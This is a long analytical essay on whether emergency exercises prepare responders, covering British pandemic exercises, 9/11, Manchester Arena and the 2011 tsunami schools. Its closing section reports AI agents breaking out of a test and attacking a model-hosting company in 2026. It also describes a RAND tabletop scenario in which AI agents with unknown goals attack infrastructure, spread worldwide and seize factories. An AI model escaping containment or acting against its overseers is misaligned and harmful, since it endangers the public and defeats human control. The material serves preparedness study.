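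Hallett identified further faults in the exercises. No British exercise before 2020 rehearsed mass testing, mass contact tracing, compulsory social distancing or a lockdown. Participants rarely asked "what if" questions. Nobody at the health department or Public Health England compared the results of Alice and Cygnus and asked how the country might slow a new disease as unfamiliar as the one in Alice and as widespread as the one in Cygnus. There was no mention of the particular needs of vulnerable people in a sample of twelve exercises.

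Only eight of 42 local resilience forums, the groups in which police, councils and health services plan together for their area, took part in Cygnus, although their members would do much of the work locally. The Local Government Association, which represents councils, obtained the report on Cygnus only in 2020, after another body had gone to court, and did not learn that Alice had taken place until 2022. Its chief executive, Mark Lloyd, said that knowing about the possible importance of quarantine would have changed local planning. He spoke with hindsight and had an interest in making this claim, but councils can hardly prepare for a measure that nobody has told them about.

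It is difficult to say how much better Britain would have done if officials had completed every action. Hallett thought the country would have been far better prepared, and she is probably right about hospitals and social care. The benefit for testing is less clear. Public Health England used "large scale" to mean a few hundred cases, so a finished plan from Alice might have covered only several hundred tests a day. Better follow-up would have repaired the weaknesses that the exercises exposed, but officials would still have had to identify what the exercises had missed.

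### The defence of the British system

Katharine Hammond directed the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, the part of the Cabinet Office that coordinated emergency planning, from August 2016 to August 2020. Her evidence to the inquiry is a thoughtful defence of the system and of general preparation. She said that nobody could reasonably anticipate and plan for everything, so the government used its risk assessment to identify the capabilities the country would need and relied on adapting them quickly when something happened. She said that writing several pandemic scenarios would have taken too many resources, and that her secretariat "did not realistically have the capacity".

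Nobody at the inquiry seriously disputed that governments can't plan for everything. Oliver Letwin, a former minister for government policy, told it that surprises would occur however much anyone planned. But a coronavirus pandemic was not very surprising. Two new coronaviruses had caused deadly outbreaks since 2002, and in 2018 the World Health Organization had put "Disease X", an unknown future infection, on its list of research priorities. Hallett rejected the suggestion, made by several departments and witnesses, that Covid-19 had been a "black swan", an event beyond reasonable foresight.

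Hammond's supporters could reply that an inquiry knows which scenario was missing, while her staff in 2016 would have had to pick it out from dozens of others. This is a fair defence against the criticism that she should have written a scenario for a coronavirus in particular, but a weaker one against the criticism that she should have written a generic scenario. Officials could have described a pandemic by how the infection spreads, whether people pass it on before they feel ill, and whether any drug works against it. Varying those three features would have covered Covid-19 without anyone having to guess the virus. The 2022 risk assessment did adopt more generic pandemic scenarios.

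Her claim about adaptation fits some of the evidence. Oliver Dowden, then a Cabinet Office minister, said that Operation Yellowhammer had made the country "match fit" for Covid-19 because the government had recruited about 15,000 extra staff who could be moved to the pandemic response. Officials had also learned more about essential supply chains and built up stocks of critical medicines. Ministers who had approved Yellowhammer had reason to praise it, but the benefit is plausible, and it would be an example of preparation for one emergency helping in a very different one. The net effect is unclear, because Yellowhammer also took staff away from pandemic planning in all four nations.

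Testing fits the claim much less well. In January 2017 Public Health England acknowledged that laboratories might run short of capacity in an outbreak, and said it was confident it had done everything possible. Its chief executive, Duncan Selbie, later told the inquiry that nobody had taken steps before the pandemic to expand capacity in an emergency. In November 2026 Hallett published a further report, on testing, tracing and isolation. LBC's *Covid-19 testing failures left government ‘effectively blind’ during pandemic, inquiry finds* reports her finding that scientists had an effective test by mid-January 2020, but that for several months Britain had no system for using it widely. In March officials gave up community testing and tracing because they lacked tests, equipment and laboratory capacity. They also knew too little about what public and private laboratories could do.

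The government eventually built a large system, which Hallett called "extremely effective". So Hammond was right that a country can adapt a small capability into a big one. But this took months while infections grew exponentially, and a measure that would have been useful in February arrived after the first lockdown had begun. How well adaptation works depends on how fast the emergency grows and how much there is to adapt. Officials could redeploy civil servants in weeks because the government already employed them. Even a list of who owned which laboratory machines would have saved time.

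The objection about cost is also partly true. Her secretariat was small, and since 2009 the Cabinet Office had moved staff from planned work to emergencies at least 32 times. In January 2019 it paused all but a few essential activities to prepare for leaving the European Union. Hallett accepted that exercises are expensive to design and run, and that they distract ministers from urgent business.

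But writing a scenario costs far less than staging an exercise, and changing one costs even less. Once 950 people had gathered for Cygnus, the organisers could have spent the last afternoon on a different question, such as what everyone would do if antiviral drugs had no effect. The Royal Academy of Engineering, which reviewed the risk assessment in 2021, recommended a range of scenarios for each risk. It also thought officials should give less weight to likelihood, which they can seldom estimate well, and more to impact and the country's ability to respond. Ministers had asked for varied pandemic scenarios in February 2017, three years before Covid-19 reached Britain. The government could have found staff for this, as it did for Yellowhammer, but it gave them other work.

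### American and South Korean exercises in 2019

In August 2019, shortly before the pandemic, the US Department of Health and Human Services ran Crimson Contagion with 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states and many hospitals, cities and companies. In the script, travellers bring a new influenza virus back from China, and 110 million Americans fall ill, of whom 586,000 die. The department's after-action report described confusion over which federal agency was in charge and who would pay, and states that did not know how to request supplies. It also warned that American manufacturers could not produce enough masks and other protective equipment.

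All of these problems recurred in the spring of 2020. The organisers had been right about where the virus would start, how it would travel and, very roughly, how many people it might kill, and they had about five months to act on what they learned. But an influenza exercise gave them little reason to worry about testing, because laboratories already had influenza tests. The first Covid-19 test kits from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention proved unreliable, and most of the country's public laboratories lost several weeks. As in Britain, the exercise revealed the general weaknesses, which officials did not fix in time, but not the problem with testing.

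The South Korean exercise seems to show that a well-chosen scenario can be useful. Reuters reported in March 2020 that about two dozen infectious disease specialists had held a tabletop exercise on 17 December 2019. In their scenario, a South Korean family falls ill with pneumonia after a trip to China, where an unidentified disease has appeared, and the infection spreads to colleagues and medical staff. The specialists worked out a procedure for identifying an unknown pathogen and methods of testing for it, and used both when the first suspected patient appeared in January. Lee Sang-won, one of the experts who led the exercise, said that it had saved much time and that its resemblance to real events was luck.

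The exercise probably saved time, but it can't account for most of South Korea's early success. A tabletop exercise with about two dozen people could not create laboratories or legal powers within a month. In 2015 a traveller had brought MERS into the country, and it spread through hospitals, infecting 186 people and killing 38. Afterwards, as Hallett describes, the country added isolation beds and built a network of public and private laboratories that could expand testing rapidly. It also changed its laws so that regulators could approve new test kits quickly in an emergency. Taiwan, which had suffered badly from SARS, also expanded its testing quickly and required people who might have been exposed to quarantine. Both governments had spent money on preparedness after an outbreak of a new coronavirus.

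The British held their own coronavirus exercise almost four years before the Korean one and discussed many of the same measures. The most obvious difference is in the follow-up. The specialists in the South Korean exercise worked for the agency that would develop the tests, and the laboratories were ready for them, whereas the British department did not assign the actions from its exercise to anyone.

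The Korean organisers were lucky in their choice of scenario, but the design of their exercise is still worth copying when planners cannot predict a threat. The organisers specified the circumstances (a family, a trip, an infected hospital) but left the cause open, so participants had to practise identifying it. Participants in Alice and Cygnus did not have to do this because they knew the disease from the start.

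### Exercise Pegasus and the new strategy

The recommendations in Hallett's 2024 report included a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years, a published report within three months of each exercise, and outside "red teams" of experts to challenge the planners' assumptions. She also told the government to rely less on single worst-case scenarios. The first large test of the reformed system was Exercise Pegasus, in autumn 2025.

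*Pandemic Preparedness* (2025), a statement to Parliament by the Department of Health and Social Care, describes Pegasus as the largest pandemic simulation in British history. Every government department, the devolved governments and local resilience forums took part. The simulated disease was a new enterovirus from a fictional island. Enteroviruses usually cause mild illness but can lead to meningitis or paralysis. On 18 September, 9 October and 30 October, participants worked through the emergence of the disease, attempts to contain it and efforts to limit the damage. The organisers planned a fourth phase, on recovery, for 2026.

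This was a clear improvement on Cygnus. Participants faced the virus at the start of the outbreak, when they could still try to stop it, and the organisers chose a virus other than influenza. In a House of Lords debate in January 2026, transcribed by Westminster Brief, a minister said that 6,000 professionals had taken part in each phase and that 2,000 members of the public had contributed through surveys and focus groups. She argued that exercises are fundamentally about making sure that the right relationships and structures are in place, a view similar to Quarantelli's.

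One member of the Lords pointed out that three separate days over six weeks cannot reproduce the exhaustion of a real pandemic, in which problems pile up and nobody gets a break. The minister replied that the organisers had used focus groups and other methods to make the exercise as realistic as possible, but this did not really answer the objection. Another member said that local resilience forums now understood their roles better but lacked the money to keep the staff they had trained. If those staff leave, most of the benefit of the exercise will be lost.

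On 25 March 2026 the UK government's *Pandemic Preparedness Strategy* (2026) replaced the 2011 influenza strategy, which officials had virtually abandoned when they first tried to use it against Covid-19. All four nations endorsed its principles, and it promises to build underlying capabilities for future pandemics of any kind, with improvements in England by 2030. The strategy draws on early findings from Pegasus. The government has promised the full report for winter 2026, more than a year after the last of the exercise's three days. The Cabinet Office's *UK Government UK COVID-19 Inquiry Response* (2025) had already warned that reports on national exercises might take up to twelve months, rather than the three months Hallett recommended. Until the full report comes out, people outside government can judge Pegasus by little more than ministers' descriptions.

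The health department acknowledged that Pegasus used a single disease, but said its lessons would apply to a range of diseases and ways of spreading. Officials used to assume much the same about influenza exercises. In both cases, lessons about command, communication and care homes may apply to other diseases, but lessons about tests, protective equipment or isolation are less likely to, because these depend on how a virus spreads. Enteroviruses often spread through contaminated hands and surfaces, so a team that had trained only on Pegasus might put too much effort into cleaning and too little into ventilation against an airborne virus.

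The old mistake was to let a single scenario determine what the whole system prepared for. One exercise on one disease does not repeat that mistake by itself, since every exercise needs some scenario. The government has begun to change this. It has said that it will adapt its plan for respiratory diseases to other routes of transmission, and it has promised a review of how the risk assessment uses additional scenarios. With the Royal Academy of Engineering, it has begun to develop a trial method that compares the country's capabilities with a broader range of events. It has also scheduled a national exercise every year from 2026 to 2030, although these need not all concern disease.

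The British system will have gone back to its old habits if the next pandemic exercise uses another enterovirus, or if the lessons of Pegasus have still not been fully implemented three years later. The department could test its claim about transfer now, at little cost, by giving the same unannounced exercise on an airborne virus to Pegasus participants and to colleagues who did not take part.

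## When the rehearsed response did not fit the event

Before Katrina and Covid-19, officials mostly failed by leaving known problems unsolved. Responders can also fail when an event breaks the assumptions behind a procedure they have prepared. This happened to American air defence staff on 11 September 2001 and to the emergency services in Manchester in 2017. Before Japan's 2011 tsunami, schoolchildren in the city of Kamaishi had learned to expect official predictions to be wrong, and nearly all escaped. At Okawa Elementary School, farther down the coast, staff kept the pupils waiting in the playground, and most of the children died.

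### The hijack protocol on 11 September

The 9/11 Commission described how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs civilian air traffic control, and NORAD, the military command that defends North American airspace, were supposed to handle a hijacking. The pilot would alert the controller by radio or by setting the aircraft's transponder, which identifies it on radar, to code 7500. The news would pass up through FAA management to a hijack coordinator in Washington, who would ask the Pentagon's command centre for an escort. The command centre would seek approval from the defence secretary's office and send orders down NORAD's chain of command. A fighter would then follow the airliner discreetly from five miles behind and report anything unusual.

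This protocol was designed for hijackings in which the aircraft was easy to identify and did not try to disappear, both agencies had time to go through their chains of command, and the hijackers did not plan to die. None of these conditions held on 11 September, and the Commission called the protocol "unsuited in every respect".

The hijackers of American Airlines Flight 11 switched off its transponder at 8:21. The controller thought something was seriously wrong, but neither he nor his supervisor suspected a hijacking. The supervisor told him to follow the standard procedure for an aircraft that had lost its radio. Three minutes later the controller heard a hijacker speaking to the passengers and realised the plane had been hijacked. Managers at the FAA's Boston Center reported the hijacking up the chain. Headquarters began to follow the protocol, but nobody there asked the Pentagon for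 an escort. At 8:34, without waiting for headquarters, Boston Center's staff began trying to reach the military directly. They even called a base in Atlantic City that no longer kept fighters on alert. Just before 8:38 they got through to NORAD's north-east sector, where the person who answered asked whether this was the real world or an exercise.

| Flight | Controllers suspected or knew of a hijacking | North-east sector heard | Crash |
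|---|---|---|---|
| American 11 | 8:24 | 8:38 | 8:46 |
| United 175 | 8:53 | 9:03 | 9:03 |
| American 77 | about 9:20 | 9:34, as missing | 9:37 |
| United 93 | 9:32 | 10:07 | 10:03 |

The military had nine minutes' notice of Flight 11, the most it received for any of the four aircraft. The sector learned that Flight 77 was missing only because its staff had telephoned to ask about Flight 11, which the FAA wrongly believed was still in the air. The controller who lost Flight 77 from his screen did not know about the events in New York and concluded that it had crashed after an electrical or mechanical failure. He and two managers searched to the west and south-west, along its planned route, but it had turned east and flew undetected towards Washington for 36 minutes.

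Boston Center bypassed the protocol that morning and gave the military its only advance warning, while Cleveland Center followed it and the military heard about United 93 four minutes after the plane had crashed. At 9:32 a Cleveland controller heard a hijacker on the flight say there was a bomb on board. About four minutes later Cleveland asked the FAA's national Command Center whether anyone had requested fighters and offered to call a nearby base itself. The Command Center replied that people well above them had to make that decision. When the Command Center raised the matter with FAA headquarters at 9:49, the official on the line said, "Oh, God, I don't know," and headquarters never asked the military for help.

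Poor communication between agencies was also a cause. The FAA, the White House and the Pentagon each set up a conference call before 9:30, but until at least 10:00 none of the calls included the right officials from both the FAA and the military. The Pentagon's operators had faulty equipment and couldn't find secure telephone numbers for the FAA. The FAA representative who finally joined at 10:17 had no responsibility for hijackings and no access to the people making decisions. Getting the right people on a working call is a response-generated demand, which officials could have practised in a flood exercise.

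Even if the fighters had arrived in time, they could have done little, because their pilots had no permission to fire. A paper exercise had exposed this gap in 1998. According to the 9/11 Commission, Richard Clarke, a White House counterterrorism official, chaired the exercise, in which terrorists seized a small jet in Atlanta, filled it with explosives and flew it towards Washington. Pentagon officials said that they could launch fighters from Langley Air Force Base in Virginia but would have to go to the president for rules on when to shoot, and that no mechanism existed for doing so. The participants reached no clear solution. Between 10:10 and 10:15 on 11 September, Vice President Cheney authorised the fighters to engage, but the last hijacked aircraft had already crashed. The order reached the sector by instant message at 10:31, and officers there didn't pass it on because they were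 unsure what it meant for the pilots. A separate group of fighters, launched at the Secret Service's request, was soon flying over Washington too, and its lead pilot had permission to decide when to shoot.

NORAD's exercises had included aircraft used as weapons, but their planners assumed that such aircraft would come from abroad, leaving time to identify and intercept them. In one proposed scenario, a hijacked airliner from overseas crashed into the Pentagon. The organisers dropped it early on because it seemed too unrealistic and distracted from the exercise's main subject, a war in Korea.

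NORAD did vary its exercises. oredigger61's *9-11*, a blog by a former member of the Commission's staff, lists what the north-east sector practised in the days before the attacks. The scenarios were a military transport behaving strangely on 6 September, a defecting Russian airliner on 7 September, drug smugglers on 8 September, and a terrorist aircraft threatening refuelling tankers in Maine on 9 September. This kind of variety is consistent with variation theory. But planners can vary only the features they think of, and the Commission found that NORAD had not recognised the threat of terrorists using airliners hijacked inside the United States as missiles.

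The exercise scheduled for 11 September simulated a bomber attack from the former Soviet Union. The 9/11 Commission concluded that the exercise had, if anything, sped up the response, because extra staff were already at their posts, although some people later suspected that it had confused the defenders. The exercise therefore did some good even though its scenario was irrelevant.

The most successful response of the morning used a skill that needed no rehearsal. At 9:25, while executives at headquarters were still discussing the idea, the Command Center stopped all departures nationwide. At 9:42 its operations manager, Ben Sliney, ordered every aircraft in the air to land at the nearest airport. Nobody had given such an order before, but about 4,500 aircraft landed without incident. Like the Coast Guard crews in Katrina, the controllers were doing their normal job on a much larger scale.

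### Manchester Arena and Exercise Winchester Accord

At about 10:31 p.m. on 22 May 2017, Salman Abedi detonated a bomb in the City Room, a foyer of the Manchester Arena, as people were leaving a concert. He killed 22 people and, according to Greater Manchester Police (2022), injured more than 1,000. Inspector Dale Sexton, the force's duty officer that night, was in initial command and declared Operation Plato, the national procedure for responding to an armed terrorist who moves from place to place attacking people. Abedi had no accomplice with a gun, so the procedure didn't match the event.

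Sexton's choice was understandable, because an officer who has just heard about an explosion can't know whether shooting will follow. Attackers in Paris had combined suicide bombs with gunfire in November 2015, and the police had rehearsed for that combination in Exercise Winchester Accord in May 2016. The Independent reported from the inquiry's hearings that in the exercise's script, bombers and gunmen attacked the Trafford Centre, a large shopping centre.

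The second volume of the Manchester Arena Inquiry (2022), chaired by Sir John Saunders, examined the emergency response. Police Professional's *Inquiry criticises failures of emergency services on night of Manchester bombing* lists the 12 key failures the inquiry identified. Sexton didn't tell the other emergency services that he had declared Plato or keep the declaration under review. He and his colleagues failed to consider zoning, the division of the scene by level of danger so that unarmed responders know where they can work. The services had no single meeting point, and their control rooms had no shared radio channel.

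For the first 40 minutes only one paramedic was in the City Room, and the first fire engine arrived more than two hours after the explosion. *Statement from Chief Fire Officer Dave Russel on the Manchester Arena Inquiry* called the fire service's response "wholly inadequate and totally ineffective". Ron Alalouff, who summarised the findings for a security trade publication, reported that better coordination and less caution might have saved one of the victims, and possibly two.

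Sexton told the inquiry that he deliberately did not inform the other services because he feared they would then not send key responders into the City Room. If so, he had realised that the rehearsed response would harm the injured and was trying to protect them. He also denied being overwhelmed. Saunders disagreed and ruled that Sexton "simply had too much to do". According to The Independent, the inquiry found that hardly anyone could reach him by telephone 26 minutes after the blast. Whichever account is right, the fire and ambulance commanders could not weigh the risk with him, and they might have known things he did not.

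Much of the inquiry's criticism concerns how the police used the script. Competent use of Plato includes telling the other services, reviewing the declaration and zoning the scene. If Sexton had done these things, commanders could have relaxed the restrictions once officers found no gunman. The script was still partly to blame, because it gave the services a reason to keep unarmed staff out of a room full of wounded people. But its effect depended on the police failing to communicate, and that failure could have done nearly as much harm after a gas explosion.

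There had also been warnings that the duty officer could be overloaded. The officer in that role during Winchester Accord had been overwhelmed, especially in the early stages, and Saunders called the exercise a "significant missed opportunity". Later in 2016, an inspector of police forces told one of Manchester's assistant chief constables that the duty officer risked having too much to do during an Operation Plato incident, according to Jersey Evening Post's *Police inspector in charge of bombing response ‘overburdened by number of tasks’*. The Independent's *Manchester Arena bombing inquiry* reports that the inspectorate also found that the force's Plato plan concentrated on tactics, said little about working with other agencies and relied too heavily on the duty officer. In a statement after the inquiry's report, the police force admitted that it had not acted on the lessons of earlier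 exercises.

Winchester Accord therefore resembled both Hurricane Pam and Exercise Cygnus. Its scenario was close to the real attack, and it exposed a weakness that would have mattered in almost any large emergency, but the police did not fix it. They could have moved some of the duty officer's tasks to colleagues without knowing whether the next attacker would carry a gun or a bomb. Better scripts could not have prevented every problem that night. The British Transport Police led policing in the area because the arena adjoins a railway station, and Greater Manchester Police, as an organisation, did not know that the concert was taking place.

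The inquiry asked for both general and scenario-specific changes. Police Professional's *Counter terror head ‘determined’ inquiry findings help shape response to terrorism* reports that Saunders wanted each service to understand the others' plans, and wanted people with experience of firearms policing and of the duty officer's job to help regularly review the Plato plan. People who have done the duty officer's job are likely to notice when a plan gives the duty officer too many tasks at once.

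### Kamaishi and Okawa

Kamaishi, an industrial port in north-east Japan, had good reason to trust its defences. Alternatives Humanitaires (2019) describes a breakwater that took three decades to build, cost about 1.6 billion US dollars and reached a world-record depth of 63 metres. The authorities had also drawn a hazard map of the areas that a tsunami would be likely to flood, and a family living outside those areas could easily conclude that it was safe.

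Toshitaka Katada, a professor at Gunma University, began working with the city's teachers in 2004 to change this attitude. According to Government of Japan (2013), he gave children three principles for evacuation: don't get fixed on assumptions, do whatever you can in the situation, and be the first to leave. A pupil who followed them would run even if the map showed the school on dry ground, and would keep climbing after reaching a refuge if there was higher ground they could get to.

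His first two years of work achieved little. When an earthquake off the Kuril Islands led to a tsunami warning in 2006, fewer than 10 per cent of the city's schoolchildren evacuated. According to the Embassy of Japan in Israel's *Disaster Management Education in Kamaishi*, the schools then reviewed how children should evacuate on the way to and from school and set aside about ten hours a year for lessons. In March 2010, teachers finished a tsunami manual, which all 14 of the city's elementary and junior high schools used.

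The tsunami came a year later, on 11 March 2011. Sankei News' *Miracles of Kamaishi as a result of following 'Three principles of evacuation'* (2011) reported that pupils fled from a 361-pupil elementary school and a neighbouring 222-pupil junior high school in the Unosumai district. The older children led the younger ones by the hand. At another elementary school, according to the documentary summary from INPUT, the 184 pupils had already gone home, and all survived without their teachers. Across the city, about 3,000 schoolchildren escaped.

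News reports called this the "Miracle of Kamaishi". Katada was reluctant to use the phrase because five of the city's children had died. He later accepted it so that later generations would remember what the children did, but that reason is not evidence about why they survived. Students and staff at the junior high school also objected because, as JAMCO's *The "Miracle" of Kamaishi* (2011) explains, they thought the word made their survival sound like luck.

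People who agree that the Kamaishi escape was not luck still disagree about why it succeeded. Katada stresses initiative and distrust of predictions. Fuka Sato, who was 11 at the time, told the Philippine Daily Inquirer that the escape was not incredible at all, and the newspaper's *‘Miracle of Kamaishi’* gave much of the credit to teachers and years of earthquake drills. Kamaishi is evidence for repeating a good routine if the drills mattered most, but for teaching people to depart from one if initiative did.

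The rise from under 10 per cent to nearly everyone does not isolate the programme's effect either. The 2006 earthquake was far away, but in 2011 the ground shook violently, which alone would have frightened many children into running. A fair comparison would be with coastal schools that had the same shaking and the same hills but no lessons from Katada. Without that comparison, the best evidence for the programme is the 184 pupils who got away on their own, because no teacher was there to give them orders, though parents or neighbours may have done so.

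Okawa Elementary School in Ishinomaki stood beside the Kitakami River, about four kilometres from the sea. The tsunami reached it 51 minutes after the earthquake. The Japan Disasters Digital Archive's *大川小津波訴訟、遺族側の勝訴が変える学校安全*, an entry on the resulting lawsuit, records that public loudspeakers told people to flee to high ground and that some children asked to climb the hill behind the school. The teachers kept them in the playground. After about 45 minutes they led the children towards slightly higher ground near the river, and the wave caught them almost at once. The principal was away that afternoon. Of the 11 staff at the school, 10 died. According to The Japan Times (2014), 74 of the 108 enrolled pupils died or remained missing.

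Parents of 23 of the children sued the city and the prefecture. In 2016 the district court blamed the decisions made that afternoon. The judge held that staff could have expected a massive tsunami once they heard city vehicles urging people to evacuate (The Japan Times, 2016). In 2018 the high court also found that the authorities had been negligent in their disaster preparations before the tsunami, according to PreventionWeb's *Japan*. The Supreme Court rejected the authorities' appeal in October 2019. Yoshioka, Saito and colleagues, in *What Can We Learn from the Okawa Elementary School Tsunami Litigation?*, call this "organisational negligence", meaning that the families did not have to prove that any particular teacher should have foreseen the wave. Yoshioka and Saito were the families' lawyers, so they had an interest in presenting the ruling as a breakthrough, but their description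 fits how the courts' reasoning changed.

The contrast between Kamaishi and Okawa suggests that people need to decide before an emergency when to leave and where to go, since a group of worried adults may not agree in time. But the Unosumai schools were right by the ocean and Okawa was four kilometres inland, so Okawa's staff had more reason to think they were safe. About 200 residents around Okawa also died, which suggests that many adults with no school procedure to follow misjudged the danger in the same way.

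Kamaishi also doesn't fit neatly into either approach. Its lessons were highly specific because they covered a single hazard, but Katada used that hazard to teach children that plans and predictions can be wrong. This is close to what Borell and Eriksson recommend, and to what the drone crews learned when trainers kept disrupting their usual routine.

### When rehearsal does harm

The laboratory experiments couldn't show whether rehearsing for one event ever leaves people worse prepared for a different one, an effect researchers call *negative transfer*. Some real emergencies are likely examples.

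Cleveland Center is the clearest example. Its staff wanted to call a military base and had time to, but did not because of the protocol. A centre with no protocol might have called, or it might not have known whom to call, since Boston reached the air defenders through an FAA facility that already had links with the military. In this case the rule about who could ask for help did harm, but the working relationship that came with it was useful.

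The fighters from Langley are another example. Their launch order didn't give the target's distance or location. They also had a generic flight plan, prepared to get aircraft quickly out of the local airspace, which sent them due east for 60 miles. The lead pilot and a controller assumed that this plan replaced the original order. The fighters flew out over the ocean when the sector wanted them near Baltimore, and they were about 150 miles away when Flight 77 hit the Pentagon. General preparation can therefore interfere with a response, just as specific preparation can. The generic plan suited most launches, but no one had planned for one in which the direction was urgent and the target was already inland.

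The teachers at Okawa may have kept the children in the playground out of habit, continuing the earthquake response when they needed to start the tsunami response. Waiting in an open space is sensible after an earthquake, when buildings may fall, but dangerous if a tsunami is coming. No court had to decide whether habit, disagreement or disbelief kept them there, and most of the people who could have explained why died.

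In Manchester, the services had prepared for gunmen, and the fear that gunmen were present was a reason to keep paramedics back. This may be negative transfer, but responders are careful after any bombing because there could be a second device, so they would have been careful even without Plato.

The cases make negative transfer plausible, but none of them proves it. They also suggest that a rule is most dangerous when the people following it don't know the assumptions behind it. If FAA managers had known that the protocol was based on a slow hijacking with a cooperative pilot, they would have had a reason to abandon it once a transponder went dead. Katada, by contrast, taught children the assumption behind the hazard map along with the map itself.

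### The cases side by side

| Event | Script | How the event departed from it | What carried over | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane Katrina, 2005 | A storm sends water over the levees of New Orleans | Some levees also broke | The lily-pad rescue method; two medical staging areas | Buses, moving hospital patients, command, communications |
| Covid-19 in the UK, 2020 | An influenza pandemic too widespread to stop, or a small outbreak of a new disease | A new virus spread like influenza | Staff recruited for leaving the EU; knowledge of supply chains | Mass testing and tracing; follow-up of earlier lessons |
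| 11 September 2001 | A hijacked aircraft stays visible while officials consult | The hijackers hid the aircraft and used them as weapons | Everyday air traffic control; extra staff present for an exercise | Requests for military help; permission to shoot |
| Manchester Arena, 2017 | Armed terrorists move around attacking people | A lone bomber, with no further attack | Little that the inquiry credited to the exercise | Sharing and reviewing the declaration; the duty officer's workload |
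| Kamaishi, 2011 | A breakwater and a map of expected flooding | The sea flooded the city anyway | The habit of leaving at once | Five children died |
| Okawa, 2011 | Pupils wait in the playground; no adequate tsunami plan | The wave reached a school four kilometres inland | Nothing evident | The decision to leave and the choice of route |

The fourth column is mostly about everyday skills and simple habits, and the last is mostly about communication between organisations and decisions that no one had clear authority to make. That fits Quarantelli's view of where responses go wrong. But counting the rows is not a good way to judge which kind of exercise works, for several reasons.

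The missed scenario looks obvious in hindsight. In August 1999 the FAA's intelligence office listed a suicide hijacking among a few possibilities but judged it unlikely, because dead hijackers could not bargain for the release of prisoners. Clarke testified that a warning about suicide hijacking would have been one more speculative theory among tens of thousands of reported threats, and probably many more. NORAD's planners rejected an airliner crash at the Pentagon as unrealistic, which now looks foolish. Outsiders cannot tell how good the planners' judgement was overall, because nobody keeps a list of the rejected ideas that really were unrealistic.

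Officials' memories can also mislead investigators. In May 2003 NORAD officers testified that the military had learned about United 93 at 9:16 and about American 77 at 9:24, which would have given it 47 minutes to respond to United 93 and 14 minutes to respond to American 77. Tapes and logs showed that United 93 was still flying normally at 9:16 and that the 9:24 warning had concerned Flight 11. Had the Commission relied on the testimony, it would have concluded that the fighters were slow and drawn the wrong lesson for future exercises. Most investigators have no such tapes. At Okawa the tsunami had washed away much of the evidence, and bereaved parents gathered much of the rest by questioning neighbours and officials.

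The cases are also a biased sample. Governments set up inquiries after many people have died, not after a city handles a chemical leak well by following its general plan, so the inquiry files contain far more failed preparation than successful preparation. Kamaishi, by contrast, became famous because its outcome was so good. Cases selected for extreme outcomes cannot show how a typical exercise programme performs.

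Investigators can seldom compare an event with a similar one for which the preparation was different. The Commission found a partial comparison in the 1999 crash of a private jet that killed the golfer Payne Stewart. Air defenders learned of that problem 28 minutes after the last normal transmission, compared with 25 minutes for Flight 11. Much of the delay on 11 September may therefore have been the time the system ordinarily took to respond when an aircraft stopped answering, regardless of what the hijack protocol required.

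Finally, each outcome had several causes, and a single event is not enough to separate their effects. At Okawa the principal was absent, the plan was inadequate, the school was far from the sea, and people living nearby also died. The district court stressed the staff's choices that afternoon and the high court the preparation in the years before, so the rulings can be cited to blame the deaths on either poor judgement or poor rehearsal. A conference abstract, *Reconsideration of the Cause of the Accident Given in the Tsunami Judgment*, reopens the question of cause and lists among its themes the responsibility of scientists and of the prefecture, and the great tsunamis of 869 and 1611.

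## AI crisis exercises and the AI incidents of 2026

By July 2026 researchers had run more than a hundred exercises about advanced AI. That month, OpenAI's AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This and a few other incidents that year are the first real events that researchers can compare with the exercise scenarios. The incidents were small compared with the catastrophes in the scenarios, so they test only some parts of them, mainly how people find out what has happened and who tells whom.

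### RAND's two-hour exercises

Most of the published exercises come from the *Day After AGI* series by RAND, an American research organisation. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, often means AI that can do every intellectual task at least as well as a person, though experts disagree about the definition. Ten to sixteen people meet for two hours without preparing. In many of the scenarios they play the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the American president in a crisis, while a facilitator plays the national security adviser. After a briefing they discuss what the president should do. In a second turn the crisis gets worse or takes an unexpected direction, and they discuss it again. Some groups then consider what the government could have done beforehand. The scenarios are set 12 to 18 months in the future, with today's politics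 and technical weaknesses mostly unchanged.

RAND's researchers think that the effects of AGI are too large and uncertain for the US government to handle mainly through policies made in advance, and that policy will more likely develop through crises. They kept the exercises short so that they could repeat them with many kinds of people. Rich Girven of RAND reported that in about a year the team had run 52 exercises on nine scenarios, for more than 1,400 player hours, or about 13 people per exercise. The web page for RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* now mentions "hundreds" of simulations. Hurricane Pam and Exercise Cygnus lasted much longer, but organisers ran each only once.

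### Robot Insurgency

The RAND scenario that deals most directly with a loss of control begins with a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. The attack kills 26 people in Los Angeles and disrupts the rest of the country, and other countries report similar attacks. Nobody knows who is responsible. One week later in game time, the players learn that AI agents with unknown goals carried out the attack, have spread through digital systems worldwide and are taking control of factories.

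*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of the exercise over two months, starting in spring 2025. The 50 players included seven current or former principals (holders of the most senior posts) and ten current or former government staff. The other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere, 15 of them junior. In the third run, nine of the twelve players were junior analysts and none had been a principal, while everyone in the fourth came from government.

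Players wanted different responses depending on who they thought was behind the attack. If they blamed China, they saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to move quickly to deter a strike on Taiwan. If they blamed terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If they thought the AI agents had acted alone, they wanted immediate cooperation with China to lock down networks. These responses conflicted, because the United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help. But players found some measures worth taking whatever the cause, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised and planning how to disable dangerous machines.

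These results partly support the case for general preparation, because some measures fitted every cause. But general preparation could not settle the choice of partners in this scenario, because that depended on a diagnosis nobody could yet make, and a wrong one might have started a war. In a flood, by contrast, dozens of organisations can start coordinating at once because everybody can see the water.

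In all four runs, players wanted to be able to shut down particular systems without shutting down everything, and to have a channel to Beijing in place before the crisis. They doubted that the government could carry out such a shutdown, which would require working with the companies that make and run the machines, some of them abroad. Players discussed the public's reaction in only two runs. Some wanted civilians to destroy dangerous machines, while others thought this would wreck equipment the country needed.

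Players in only one run pointed out that the AI agents would probably have compromised the telephone and data networks, so officials could not rely on their usual means of communication. Officials had the same problem after Hurricane Katrina, but phones keep working during a two-hour tabletop discussion, so the players had little reason to think of it.

### Other scenarios in the series

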